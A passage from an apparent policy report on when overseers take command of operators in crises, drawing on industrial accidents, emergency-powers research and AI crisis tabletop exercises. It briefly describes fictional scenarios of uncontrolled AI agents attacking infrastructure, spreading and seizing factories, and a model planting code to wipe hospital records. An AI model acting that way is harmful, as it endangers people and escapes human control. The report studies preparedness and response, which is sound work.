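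After that failure, Chu's team went from reviewing BP's proposals to setting conditions and demanding alternatives. The change was clearest in mid-July, when BP fitted a tight cap and closed it. If the well was damaged underground, the trapped oil could burst through the seabed, where nobody could cap it. The pressure was lower than expected, which could mean a leak or a depleted reservoir. BP wanted to keep the cap closed, while several government scientists leaned towards reopening it. Overnight, a government hydrologist, Paul Hsieh, built a model showing that a depleted reservoir could explain the readings. The government let the cap stay shut, at first for a day at a time. In August, BP waited for authorization from Admiral Thad Allen, who led the federal response, before cementing the well, as IADC's *The Static Kill and the Death of the Macondo Well* recounts.

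BP agreed with the decision to leave the cap closed, but it would have had to open the valves if the government had decided otherwise. In that practical sense, the government was in command of the well. It still could not dismiss BP, because the company had the drill ships, underwater robots and crews who could work a mile down. When people demanded that the government push BP aside, Allen asked what it would replace BP with.

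The government also responded to the accident with a stop order, a six-month ban on deepwater drilling elsewhere in the Gulf. Drilling companies sued, and a federal judge blocked the ban within four weeks. The government then issued a revised one. The government's direction of BP's work on the well faced no comparable test in court.

### Boeing 737 MAX, 2019 to 2026

A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia on March 10, 2019, killing a total of 346 people on board. Flight-control software that could push the nose down after a false sensor reading contributed to both crashes. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the aircraft three days after the second crash, after many other countries had already done so.

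The FAA's order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), grounded both models. Planes already in the air could continue to their next planned landing but not take off again. The FAA could permit flights without passengers for storage, repairs or testing. The order had no end date, but anyone with a substantial interest in it could ask a federal appeals court to review it within 60 days. The FAA based the order on wreckage from the crash and satellite tracking of the flight, so it did not have to rely on Boeing's word.

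Boeing continued to run its own business during the grounding. It kept building the aircraft though it could not deliver them, and by late 2019 an analyst expected 386 to be in storage at year's end (Fortune, 2019). Boeing also designed the repair. The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020) shows that the company submitted new software, the FAA tested it on the ground and in the air, and regulators from Brazil, Canada and Europe helped evaluate pilot training. Experts not involved in the original approval reviewed the changes. The FAA lifted the grounding on November 18, 2020, after 20 months, the longest grounding of a jetliner in US history (Levin, 2020). For existing US aircraft, the FAA replaced the grounding with a directive requiring the repairs before any further flight, according to its *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* (2020).

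Every new aircraft needs an airworthiness certificate before delivery, and Boeing employees had been issuing these on the FAA's behalf. In November 2019 the FAA took back this one task, telling Boeing that it would issue the certificates itself until it was confident in the company's quality control and production (AIN, 2019). This gave the FAA a veto over each aircraft, but it did not let the agency decide how Boeing built them.

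The FAA kept that veto long after the grounding ended. From September 29, 2025, it let Boeing issue certificates for some aircraft again, in alternate weeks (FAA, 2025). It compared its inspections with Boeing's for eight months and found similar results, so from July 20, 2026, it returned the task for all 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, more than six and a half years after taking it back (FAA, 2026). New problems explain some of the delay, including a panel that blew out of a 737 MAX in flight in January 2024. The FAA still does much of the checking on new designs. When it approved a smaller version of the 737 MAX in August 2026, it said it had performed or directly reviewed significant safety-critical work (FAA, 2026).

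Alternating weeks, as the FAA did with Boeing, is a good way to decide when to hand a task back. The FAA could compare Boeing's work with its own and still reverse the decision, whereas Michigan's governor and the army in Hawaii had to judge whether an emergency was over.

| Accident | Takeover of operating decisions | Outside review of the overseer | Control handed back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fukushima | Partial: some reactor decisions, then leadership of a joint headquarters | None at the time; strong inquiries afterwards | Headquarters closed in December 2011, but the state took a majority of TEPCO's votes in 2012 |
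| Three Mile Island | None | Presidential commission reported within seven months | Not needed |
| Deepwater Horizon | Substantial, but only over the well | Presidential commission afterwards | Yes, once the well was sealed in September 2010 |
| 737 MAX | None | Courts open; international panel reviewed the original approval | Flights after 20 months, certificates after more than six years |

### Whether stopping is itself safe

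An aircraft on the ground is harmless, so the FAA could remove the danger by banning flights and then take 20 months over the repair. A reactor remains dangerous after shutdown because its fuel still produces heat, at first about 6 or 7 percent of the full-power level, then about 1 percent after an hour and half a percent after a day. Unit 1 at Fukushima produced 1,380 megawatts of heat at full power, so a day after shutdown it still produced about 7 megawatts, enough to boil away roughly ten tonnes of water an hour. The crew at the Macondo well had nothing they could switch off.

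A stop order is not enough when somebody has to keep acting, which probably explains much of the difference between the 737 MAX and the two takeovers. Three Mile Island also had a hot core, but the company restored cooling within a day. When stopping is unsafe, overseers seem to take command mainly if the operator is also visibly failing.

Officials had reason to distrust the operator in all four accidents, so distrust explains less about who took over. The NRC responded by sending its own people to the plant, and the FAA by using evidence from outside Boeing. Kan's office could do neither at first, and went to the operator's head office for its facts. Independent information can therefore partly substitute for command.

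The effect of expertise is less clear. Chu's scientists enabled the government to oversee BP better, but also to overrule it. Kan's office took charge with far less knowledge, which made its interventions worse. A regulator with good engineers may therefore be more willing to take over, though it should also be better at recognising when it doesn't need to. Four famous accidents are too few to show which effect is stronger.

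### Stopping an AI model that others depend on

Switching off an AI model would be like grounding an aircraft if its users could easily do without it. Airlines cancelled flights or used other aircraft, and a company that loses its coding assistant can usually wait or change supplier. If copies of a model have escaped to other people's computers, the problem is more like the Macondo well.

A model that hospitals or power grids depend on is more like the reactor. Suppose hospitals use it to check prescriptions for dangerous combinations, and a grid operator uses it to predict demand and schedule power stations. Switching it off removes whatever danger it poses, but also those services. The hospitals would need pharmacists to check prescriptions by hand, and the grid operator would need its old forecasting software and people who remembered how to run it.

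In the invented freight incident, late detection left 58 hours to decide and 12 to carry out the decision. If hospitals first need 48 hours to arrange manual checks, carrying out the decision takes 60 hours, which leaves only 10 to decide. The regulator can recover most of the lost time by warning the hospitals as soon as it learns of the incident, so that they prepare while it is still deciding. It can also stop the model immediately for everyone else.

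Such a staged stop could follow the 737 MAX order. Hospitals could get a short, fixed period to switch over, just as aircraft were allowed to finish their flights. Engineers could keep an isolated copy running to find the fault, just as the order exempted test flights. But the FAA knew which airlines flew the aircraft, and a regulator may not know which hospitals use a model built into another company's software. It would have to collect that information before an incident.

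An older version of the model could also replace the faulty one, much as airlines flew older 737s, provided that it doesn't share the fault and the developer has kept it ready. Requiring backups in advance would make a later stop order safer and leave less reason for a takeover. Without a backup, hospitals might still need a dangerous model for another two days when its developer wants to switch it off immediately to limit its own liability. The regulator would then have to issue a direction order to keep the model running, and would share responsibility for whatever the model did in that time.

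## Cross-national statistics on states of emergency

Cross-national datasets cover minor emergencies, such as a three-week emergency after a flood, as well as famous ones. Researchers usually count declarations of a state of emergency, or the years in which a country was under one, and compare these counts with scores for civil rights or democracy.

The statistics include national declarations even when officials took over nothing. They exclude takeovers made without a national declaration, so AIG, Fannie Mae and Flint would all be missing. They therefore cannot show how often a regulator ends up running a company. They are more useful for studying the loss of outside review and the failure to hand power back, but only in national governments.

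### An index of emergency powers

The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt have done much of this research. Their book chapter *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* describes an index that scores 351 current and defunct constitutions on six elements:

| Element | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Who declares an emergency | The legislature or a court | The head of government or the cabinet |
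| Who must approve it | The legislature or a court | Nobody |
| Permitted grounds | Only war and natural disasters | Internal security or "general danger" |
| Dissolving parliament | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Suspending basic rights | None | All |
| Censorship and expropriation | Neither | Expropriation without due compensation |

Each element counts equally and is scored from 0 to 1. The first three measure how easily a government can declare an emergency, and the last three measure what it gains by doing so. Suppose a constitution lets a prime minister declare an emergency without anyone's approval, but only for a war or natural disaster, and then suspend some rights but do nothing else on the list. It scores 1, 1 and 0 on the first three elements, which average 0.67, and 0, 0.67 and 0 on the last three, which average 0.22. Its overall score is 0.44.

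Democracies and autocracies have the same average score, 0.31, so the written rules are a poor guide to how a country is governed. Some safeguards have become more common. The share of emergency provisions that forbid dissolving the legislature during an emergency rose from 3.9 percent in 1979 to 15 percent in 2017. Such a rule would have closed the loophole Hindenburg used. But among constitutions with emergency provisions, the share that let the head of state declare an emergency also rose, from 59 percent in 1950 to 81 percent in 2017.

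The index has no element for who can end an emergency or who can judge whether the government's measures are legal. Bjørnskov and Voigt list both among the questions every emergency constitution must answer, but they knew of no data that tracked legal monitoring over time. Two constitutions could both score 0.44 even if one made emergencies lapse after a month and let courts hear challenges, while the other did neither.

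The index also leaves out statutes and decrees. Other datasets fill some of these gaps. *Emergency powers in democratic states* (Rooney, 2019) codes the formal emergency rules of all democracies from 1800 to 2012. For the pandemic, Lex-Atlas: Covid-19's *Emergency Powers Data* distinguishes declarations under a constitution from those under a statute.

### Declarations and broken rules

The wording of a constitution seems to affect how often governments declare emergencies. *This time is different?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2021) reviews the authors' earlier finding that governments declare more emergencies where the constitution makes it easier. They found the same pattern among largely autocratic governments in *Terrorism and Emergency Constitutions in the Muslim World* (2022). But countries without constitutional emergency provisions were more likely to declare an emergency than countries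 with them, and usually did so under a statute.

A government can break its constitution by declaring an emergency unlawfully, by using powers it does not have, or by continuing the emergency for too long. In *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022) looked for all three in 853 declarations and classed 115 (about 13 percent) as unlawful. Autocracies broke the rules more often than democracies. Political turmoil led to unlawful emergencies more often than natural disasters did.

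Bjørnskov and colleagues also looked separately at 97 emergencies declared in response to domestic events. Among these, the risk was higher in countries that were in recession, had constitutions listing more grounds for an emergency, or had two-chamber parliaments. In particular, unlawful emergencies were more common where a second chamber had to approve the declaration. This may simply be because each extra approval is another rule that a government can break, so the finding does not show that the second chamber did any harm.

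The 13 percent figure also leaves out governments that technically comply with a weak rule. From 2017, for example, Egypt's president repeatedly let a state of emergency expire and declared a new one a few days later.

### Deaths after natural disasters

Governments usually justify emergency powers by claiming that these powers save lives. Bjørnskov and Voigt tested this claim with natural disasters, which governments cannot stage. Their data covered up to 122 countries from 1990 to 2011, but only years when a disaster affected at least one in a thousand inhabitants. They estimated how many people died, adjusting for the number affected and for differences in population, income and type of government.

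Bjørnskov and Voigt report that more people died in disasters where the constitution gave the executive more advantages during an emergency. The power to suspend rights accounted for most of this difference. Human rights also suffered more where it was easier to declare an emergency, especially when the disaster was severe.

Bjørnskov and Voigt's explanation is that governments use the extra powers for their own purposes. A government that can censor the press can hide a failed rescue, and one that takes control of relief may get in the way of private efforts. The main rival explanation is that countries with permissive constitutions differ in other ways. For example, they may have badly enforced building codes or corrupt local officials, which would lead to earthquake deaths whatever the constitution allowed. The study mostly compared countries with one another, so it could not rule this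 out.

One of the study's results favours the rival explanation. The link between permissive constitutions and deaths was about the same whether or not the government had declared an emergency, and a government can hardly misuse emergency powers it has not activated. Bjørnskov and Voigt note that their estimates for declared emergencies were less precise, so they may have missed a difference. They also found that disaster-prone countries did not have more permissive constitutions, which rules out one simple form of reverse causation. The study gives good reason to doubt that broad emergency powers save lives, but much weaker evidence that they cause deaths.

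### Democratic decline under emergencies

*Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney 2020) examined sixty democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 75 percent more likely to decline under a state of emergency.

The 75 percent figure is a relative increase in the rate of decline, not the share of democracies that declined. If 4 in every 100 democracies declined in an ordinary year, a 75 percent increase would bring this to 7 in 100. If the ordinary rate were 20 in 100, the same increase would bring it to 35.

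The paper's first edition, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), gave the increase as 59 percent, also for sixty democracies over the same years. The estimate therefore seems to depend quite heavily on how the researchers set up the analysis. In that edition, Lührmann and Rooney compared an emergency to a fever, which can be a symptom of an illness and also make it worse. The correlation would be much the same whether emergencies cause democratic decline or are a symptom of it.

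### Why a raw comparison overstates the effect

Leaders who already want to weaken courts and parliaments have more reason to declare emergencies, and their countries would be at higher risk of democratic decline even without one. The table below uses invented numbers. Each case is one democracy in one year, and an emergency raises the risk of decline by a quarter whether or not the leader wants to weaken these institutions.

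| Leader's aim | Declines without an emergency | Declines under an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Wants to weaken checks | 20 of 100 (20%) | 15 of 60 (25%) |
| Does not | 28 of 700 (4%) | 7 of 140 (5%) |
| All leaders | 48 of 800 (6%) | 22 of 200 (11%) |

Emergencies made decline 25 percent more likely, but a researcher who saw only the bottom row would conclude that the increase was 83 percent (11 compared with 6). The estimate would be too high because leaders who want to weaken checks account for 30 percent of the emergency cases but only an eighth of the others.

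Researchers can't observe leaders' aims directly. They can control for signs of them, such as whether democracy was already declining, but some of the difference in aims will remain. The danger itself creates a similar problem, because an insurgency can lead to both a state of emergency and a loss of civil liberties, even under a leader with no ambition to rule alone.

Natural disasters help to separate these explanations because they occur regardless of what a leader wants. Peltz's *The abuse of emergency provisions* studied consolidated democracies from 1973 to 2018 and found no decline in democracy associated with natural disasters. Emergencies over domestic, man-made events were associated with a decline. This suggests that a declaration alone does little damage, and that much depends on who makes it and why. But an emergency after a flood may also be local and short, and it gives a leader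 less excuse to arrest opponents. Peltz also found less abuse in countries with an independent high court and an opposition able to investigate the government.

Selection can also hide an effect. A leader who wants more power may govern by decree instead of formally declaring an emergency, because a declaration attracts attention. That country then goes into the comparison group, which makes emergencies look less harmful than they are.

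The Israel Democracy Institute examined five countries that had been stable democracies and later moved substantially towards autocracy. It found that leaders used formal emergency powers, other extraordinary powers that worked in the same way, and claims of urgency to justify ordinary measures. The study is useful evidence of how emergencies can help a leader dismantle checks, but it cannot show how often they do, because it did not include democracies that declared emergencies and remained stable.

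### Checks during the Covid-19 pandemic

The pandemic made it unusually easy to compare governments, because nearly all of them faced the same virus at about the same time. By May 10, 2020, 99 governments had declared a state of emergency, according to Bjørnskov and Voigt. They concluded that political incentives largely explained which governments did so, and that many governments used the pandemic as a pretext to restrict the media.

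They also found that governments used executive decrees instead of declaring emergencies. Argentina's president issued about fifty emergency decrees without declaring an emergency, and India's government imposed a national lockdown by decree without involving parliament. This supports Ferejohn and Pasquino's view that a count of declarations misses much emergency government. Undeclared emergencies are also not necessarily milder. Among 23 European countries, those that relied on disaster or health laws shifted more power to the executive, on average, than the ten that used emergency provisions, although the ten restricted movement and assembly more.

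The strongest contrary evidence comes from Ginsburg and Versteeg's *The Bound Executive* (2020). They surveyed more than a hundred countries in the first months of the pandemic, recording the legal basis each government used and whether courts, legislatures or local governments had checked it. Courts in many countries insisted on proper procedure and weighed restrictions against rights, and some ordered governments to do more against the virus. Legislatures supervised the response and passed new laws, and local governments resisted national policies. In a shorter account, *COVID-19 and the Bound Executive*, they write that these findings cast serious doubt on the idea of an executive "unbound" in a crisis. The findings count against Posner and Vermeule, who expected courts and legislatures to do little until the danger had faded.

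*Executive Overreach and Underreach in the Pandemic* gives a very different account of the same months, describing them as a "textbook example" of leaders consolidating power while parliaments and courts avoided responsibility, though it notes that some leaders did almost nothing. Both accounts can be accurate, because a court can strike down a curfew while the government keeps its power to impose another, and a survey of a hundred countries will find plenty of active courts even if many others did nothing.

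Formal access to a court is a poor measure of the review courts actually provide. Gárdos-Orosz's *Constitutional Courts in States of Emergency* compares Hungary, Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia. All four constitutions keep constitutional review running in an emergency, yet the courts' performance varied considerably. Parliaments can also exist without being able to act. In March 2020 Serbia's government banned gatherings of more than 100 people. Four days later it declared an emergency and argued that the ban prevented parliament from meeting to confirm the declaration.

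The pandemic disrupted elections less than many people had feared. Between February 2020 and February 2022, countries postponed 80 elections but held about twice as many on schedule, according to *Democratic health in the corona pandemic*. In the first eight months of 2020, no democracy postponed an election without agreeing on a new date.

In *Covid and the Constitution*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026) found that unlawful pandemic emergencies were substantially more likely in democracies, the reverse of the pattern in their earlier data. Both permissive emergency provisions and a better rule of law raised the risk. This may be because breaches are easier to find where lawyers and judges can safely criticise the government, or because democracies have more rules to break.

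*COVID-19 and democracy*, a review of pandemic research, cites a study by Lewkowicz and colleagues that found less risk of democratic backsliding where the rule of law was stronger. A strong rule of law thus does not seem to have made the lasting damage worse. The lawfulness of an emergency is therefore a poor guide to whether democracy recovered from it.

### Whether governments gave the powers back

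*Returning to the Status Quo Ante?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2024) is the broadest test of theories about how emergencies end. It measures how long countries took to return to their earlier levels of civil liberties and institutional quality across 850 emergencies. A fair share returned very quickly, others took a long time, and some may never have returned. Countries whose constitutions gave the executive more emergency power took longer.

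This counts against the strong form of Agamben's thesis, in which emergency rule steadily becomes normal government. It supports Rossiter more, who wanted strict limits from the start. The selection problem applies here too, because a country that gives its executive broad powers may have weak institutions in other respects. Also, the study measured conditions in the country, which can recover while the emergency powers remain in law.

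Within Europe alone, Covid-19 emergencies lasted from 65 days in Estonia to 861 in France, by one count. A long emergency doesn't prove lasting damage, since the pandemic itself lasted for years. La Placa (2025), in *Pandemic and Constitutional Degradation, a ‘Long Covid’ Effect*, argues that some countries did suffer lasting damage, including Hungary, Turkey and Tunisia. All three had leaders who were concentrating power for other reasons, so they illustrate the selection problem.

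All fifty US governors adopted sweeping emergency measures during the pandemic. *Gubernatorial Emergency Powers* (Schwab, 2026) describes how many state legislatures afterwards stripped governors of emergency powers that had built up over generations, not just the ones used in the pandemic. Schwab considers this a shortsighted overcorrection that may be unconstitutional. These rollbacks show that emergency powers can shrink after a crisis as well as grow.

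### Emergencies with little time to decide

Few of these studies measure how long a government had to decide, so they can barely test whether urgency puts overseers in command. The type of disaster is a rough substitute, since earthquakes and floods allow much less time than droughts or most epidemics. If fast declarations save lives, the benefit should be clearest in sudden disasters. Bjørnskov and Voigt found that more people died in these disasters where declaring an emergency was relatively easy, with no clear equivalent for slower ones. This finding has the same weakness as their other results on deaths, but it gives no support to the claim that removing approval requirements saves lives when time is short.

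Terrorist attacks are also sudden. Bjørnskov and Voigt found that governments became substantially more repressive after declaring an emergency in response to terrorism, and that countries under an emergency were more likely to suffer further attacks. The second finding may arise because governments declare emergencies when they expect more attacks.

Ginsburg and Versteeg accept that their findings may not apply to every crisis. They argue that checks worked in the pandemic because it moved slowly, information was spread across the country, and national leaders needed local governments to carry out their policies. They think the executive is less constrained in a national security crisis. A fast-moving AI incident would fall between the two. Officials might have only hours to decide, as in an attack, but they would depend on the developer and the affected firms, much as national leaders depended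 on local governments in the pandemic. That dependence could limit officials even before a court or legislature has time to act.

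## Experiments and crisis exercises

Researchers cannot rerun the AIG rescue with an extra month to decide, so they compare small groups put under pressure with groups left alone. Many of these experiments bear on the threat-rigidity hypothesis, which the organisational researchers Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton proposed in 1981. They argued that people under threat use less information and let fewer people decide. If they are right, emergencies would tend to concentrate power even where no law encouraged it and nobody sought it.

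### The threat-rigidity hypothesis

A threat in this theory is an event that people expect to harm their vital interests, as Amabile and Conti (1999) explain. An organisation facing one is supposed to change in four steps:

1. Messages arrive faster than people can deal with them, so they use fewer sources and rely more on what they already know.
2. Decisions move up the hierarchy. Procedures become more formal, and people who disagree come under pressure to fall in line.
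3. With less information and fewer voices, the organisation falls back on the response it has practised most.
4. That response may work well if the danger resembles earlier ones. If the danger is new, it can make matters worse.

Staw and his co-authors based this argument on earlier studies and ran no experiments. According to Psych Safety's *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, a summary of their paper, much of the evidence about individuals dated from the 1940s and 1950s, and they considered their conclusions more speculative than they would have liked. They also expected the opposite effect, with leaders losing influence and dissent growing, when a group blames its own failings or doubts that it can win. A developer whose model caused an incident could easily be in that position, so control might loosen inside the company while it tightened inside the regulator.

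The theory concerns power moving up within one organisation, whereas a takeover moves it from one organisation to another. The theory's third step may even make a takeover less likely. A regulator has mostly practised inspecting and forbidding, so a frightened regulator would probably issue a stop order, and may be slow to notice that stopping is not enough. An army has mostly practised giving orders, so a frightened army would probably give them. The grounding of the 737 MAX and military rule in Hawaii fit this pattern, though each has other explanations.

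### Threat, uncertainty and time pressure

"Stress" can mean at least three things in this research: threat, the prospect of losing something important; uncertainty, not knowing what is happening or what would help; and time pressure, having less time than the decision needs. These often occur together, but not always. For example, a developer might learn that its model has planted code that will wipe a hospital's records in sixty days, and know exactly how to remove it. The threat is serious, but there is little uncertainty or time pressure.

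Time pressure is a reason to have fewer people decide, but uncertainty is a reason to consult more people, since one of them may know the answer. A fast-moving AI incident would probably involve several such conditions at once, so an experiment that varies only one is a limited guide to it.

### Who defers to whom in the laboratory

Deborah Gladstein and Nora Reilly tested both halves of the theory in 1985 with groups of management students playing a business simulation, the Tycoon Game. They used possible losses and time pressure to raise the threat. Groups under greater threat used less information, as predicted, but control did not become more concentrated. Because the threat combined losses with time pressure, the result is only weak evidence about the effect of either alone.

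Driskell and Salas (1991), in *Group Decision Making Under Stress*, looked more closely at rank. Their participants were 78 male students at a US Navy technical school. Each believed his partner was a man he saw on video, either a lieutenant who outranked him or a seaman who ranked below him. On each of 25 slides, the participant judged which of two checkerboard patterns contained more white, saw his partner's choice, and then made a final decision. The patterns had no clear right answer, and the experimenters had faked most of the disagreements.

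Some participants did the task under normal conditions. The experimenters told the others that tear gas would enter the room during it, and that only their own final scores would count for the team. They never released any gas. The table gives the share of disagreements in which participants kept their original answer.

| Participant's rank | Normal conditions | Under threat |
|---|---|---|
| Below his partner | 57.0% | 41.1% |
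| Above his partner | 73.3% | 59.5% |

Junior and senior men both deferred more under threat, but if threat centralised authority, the senior men should have deferred less. They gave way in 26.7 percent of disagreements under normal conditions and 40.5 percent under threat. The gap in deference between the ranks was 16.3 percentage points without the threat and 18.4 with it, and an increase that small could easily be chance.

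This is good evidence that fear does not automatically make senior people stop listening. It is much weaker evidence about whether fear makes them take command, because each participant made his own final choice and could not take over his partner's. Someone can listen more and still take charge, as Prime Minister Kan did at Fukushima when he went to the plant for facts. The threat also came with extra responsibility, and neither one shortened the time participants had to decide.

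Driskell and Salas describe earlier studies with mixed results. In Hamblin's 1958 experiment, groups accepted the leader's suggestions more readily under stress. But Lanzetta found in 1955 that stressed four-person groups asked for more opinions and competed less for leadership, and Torrance found that leaders of military teams sought others' judgement more. The results are mostly consistent in showing that junior people defer more under stress, but they differ on what leaders do.

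Deference can be dangerous when the person in charge is failing. Driskell and Salas cite a 1971 flight-simulator study in which captains pretended to be partly incapacitated during the final approach. A quarter of the simulated flights crashed because the first officer did not take control. This suggests two opposite risks in AI incidents. A regulator may wait too long to overrule a developer that is plainly failing, or the developer's engineers may stop offering what they know once an official seems to be in charge. Hamblin also found that groups tended to replace a leader who had no obvious solution to the crisis. The industrial accidents were closer to this pattern, with officials taking over from operators who seemed to be losing control.

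Changing who decides during an incident can itself cause problems. *Asymmetry in structural adaptation* reports on 93 four-person teams in a command-and-control simulation. Teams that had decided things separately adapted badly when the researchers centralised their decisions, while teams switching the other way adapted more easily. The study varied structure without adding a threat, but it is still evidence against assuming that centralising saves time, at least when the people involved have never worked that way before. It also suggests that when an overseer keeps control for years, the main reason is probably not that people find it hard to work independently again.

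The hypothesis has since become far more popular than this evidence justifies. *Old Habits Die Hard* (DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues, 2025) reviewed more than four decades of research that used it and found that researchers often ignored its assumptions and core arguments. The paper calls for clearer definitions of the threats that produce rigidity and more research on when rigidity occurs. The laboratory evidence is thin for both claims, but it is stronger for the one about information than for the one about control.

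### The centralisation thesis in real crises

Historians and political scientists have long made a similar claim about governments. In 1940 the sociologist Hertzler examined dictatorships from Caesar to Napoleon and found that practically all of them followed a period of stress or emergency. But he started with dictatorships, so his result doesn't show how many emergencies produced no dictator.

Paul 't Hart, Uriel Rosenthal and Alexander Kouzmin used case studies of crises instead. *Crisis Decision Making*, their 1993 article, revisited the "centralization thesis" and argued that centralisation was only one of several patterns. Sometimes people close to the event made the decisions, with or without formal permission. The plant manager at Fukushima later did this when he kept pumping seawater while his superiors were trying to centralise. In other cases, leaders put off deciding altogether.

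These exceptions show that crises do not always centralise government. Authority can also move in two directions at once. A prime minister may take over the largest decisions while local staff handle hundreds of smaller ones that nobody in the capital knows about. In judging a takeover, which decisions moved matters more than whether the government became more centralised overall.

### Public support for stronger powers

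Posner and Vermeule argued that legislators hand over power because a frightened public will not tolerate refusal. Survey experiments can test part of this by making a threat vivid for some people and then asking what they would accept.

In 2004 Mark Landau, Sheldon Solomon and colleagues reported that American students reminded of death or of September 11 expressed more support for President Bush and his counterterrorism policies than other students did. The students answered in the same session, so the experiments could not show whether the effect lasted. People who support a leader may also still oppose removing limits on that leader. Reminders of death now look like a less reliable way to change opinions, too. Many Labs 4, a replication project at about twenty laboratories, found no clear sign of a related effect, in which thinking about death makes Americans favour a writer who praises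 their country.

Covid-19 allowed researchers to study a prolonged threat. *Civil Liberties in Times of Crisis* (Alsan, Braghieri and colleagues, 2023) surveyed hundreds of thousands of people in fifteen countries. Many were willing to give up some liberties for better public health. People more exposed to health risks were generally more willing, but economically disadvantaged people were less so. In the experimental part of the study, giving people new information changed their answers. Willingness declined gradually as the pandemic went on and then levelled off.

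The decline is somewhat reassuring, but because it levelled off, governments cannot rely on public opinion alone to end emergency measures. Public opinion could be even less reliable in an AI emergency. Lockdowns restricted nearly everyone, whereas orders to an AI developer would restrict a company that many people might already blame for the incident, so voters would have less personal reason to want the orders lifted.

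### Officials in simulated AI crises

Crisis exercises are less controlled than experiments, but their players and problems are more realistic. RAND, a US research organisation, has run a series of two-hour exercises on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. Girven, writing for RAND, counts 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year and more than 1,400 player hours, and says the aim is preparedness, not prediction.

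The closest match to a fast-moving incident is the scenario that Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*. They ran it four times, starting in spring 2025, with players acting as the US president's senior national security advisers. In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, the government learns that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are spreading around the world and taking over factories.

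The 50 players across the four groups were 17 current or former government officials and 33 analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Only the last group consisted entirely of people with government experience.

All four groups wanted to shut down systems the AI might have infected and disconnect critical infrastructure before the AI could spread to it. They also wanted to attack the AI itself, with ideas ranging from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. Some players would have asked civilians to destroy dangerous machines, but others replied that this could wreck equipment the country would need for its recovery.

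Most of these measures would apply to people other than the AI's developer. The owner of an infected data centre, or of a thousand delivery robots, may have done nothing wrong and may never have dealt with an AI regulator. A law that allows orders only to frontier developers would not cover these owners. The players also doubted that the government could carry out a large shutdown, because it did not know which systems were most vulnerable and it would need help from the companies that made and ran them.

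The scenario probably encouraged some of these choices. In its first turn, the government was already considering shutting down digital systems, and the players discussed courses of action that their fictional staff had prepared, so it is not very surprising that every group discussed shutdowns. The players' reaction to uncertainty is more informative, as they said that not knowing whether more attacks were coming would push them towards more aggressive and preventive action, even if it was disruptive. Uncertainty may therefore lead officials to take more drastic action even when they consult more widely.

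Smith and colleagues record no plan for ending any of these measures, although players in two runs raised security and civil rights concerns about building shutdown switches into products. The lack of exit plans is weak evidence that real officials would forget to make them, because the organisers asked about information, capabilities and response plans, and the scenario ended a week into the crisis. But agencies may turn such exercises into real response plans, and a plan copied from these discussions would cover how to disconnect a data centre but not who reconnects it.

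### How players judged the time available

The clearest evidence on urgency comes from a different RAND scenario, described in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025). Six groups first learned that China had begun a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within twelve months. Then a leading US company said it had already crossed the AGI threshold and asked for government support. Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured more aggressive action, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual processes.

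Players in a group had the same facts, so their disagreement came from how they judged the time left, which depended partly on how they defined AGI. This fits the earlier worry about who estimates the decision window. It does not show that urgency alone caused anyone to bypass procedure, because a player who already wanted to beat China had a reason to think time was short.

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with fifteen to twenty senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model backed by the players' own government, for cyberattacks. The players spent time debating whether this was a national crisis. They depended on the developer for information about the model's risks, and taking action would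 have meant admitting that the government had backed a dangerous product.

In the second turn, a rival released an equally capable model that had few safeguards and that anyone could download. The government lost its leverage over the first developer. The players wanted thresholds agreed in advance and their own technical experts. They also saw public funding and government purchasing as ways to get more information from developers. These measures are much closer to constraint than to command, although a government that pays a company can use that money as leverage to demand other things.

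The scenario seems to affect which powers players want. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), 119 people in ten exercises faced a pandemic from an AI-designed virus that had escaped by accident. A central question was whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people trying to make weapons with them. Players gave top priority to biological surveillance and early warning, which would give decision-makers more time without putting anyone in command of an AI company.

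Some games cover much longer periods. Adler's *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* describes a game for about a dozen players based on AI 2027, a forecast of very rapid AI progress. One person played the US president and another the AI. Each half-hour round represented a few months. At that speed, players would have only a few minutes for a court case that really takes six weeks, and would more likely skip it. Games like this can explore rivalry between governments, but they may make slow checks look useless because nobody has time to play them.

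CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* came out of a full-day exercise that the Canadian think tank held in spring 2025 with the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. The paper examines several possible futures and urges governments to assess and address the most challenging ones immediately. A full-day exercise leaves more time to think about consequences than a shorter one, but puts less pressure on participants to choose.

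### Agencies with lawyers, statutes and rivals

An experiment with students and checkerboards doesn't capture how the law affects a takeover. A laboratory group can change its leader by agreeing to listen to someone else, while a regulator that wants to run a company needs legal authority, or at least a lawyer's opinion that it has that authority. This requirement can slow a takeover, but lawyers can also make one possible, as the New York Fed's lawyers helped to do at AIG.

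A player who disconnects a simulated data centre will not be sued by its owner or questioned by a legislative committee. This could make players bolder than real officials. But nobody will blame them for a disaster they failed to prevent either, which could make them more restrained.

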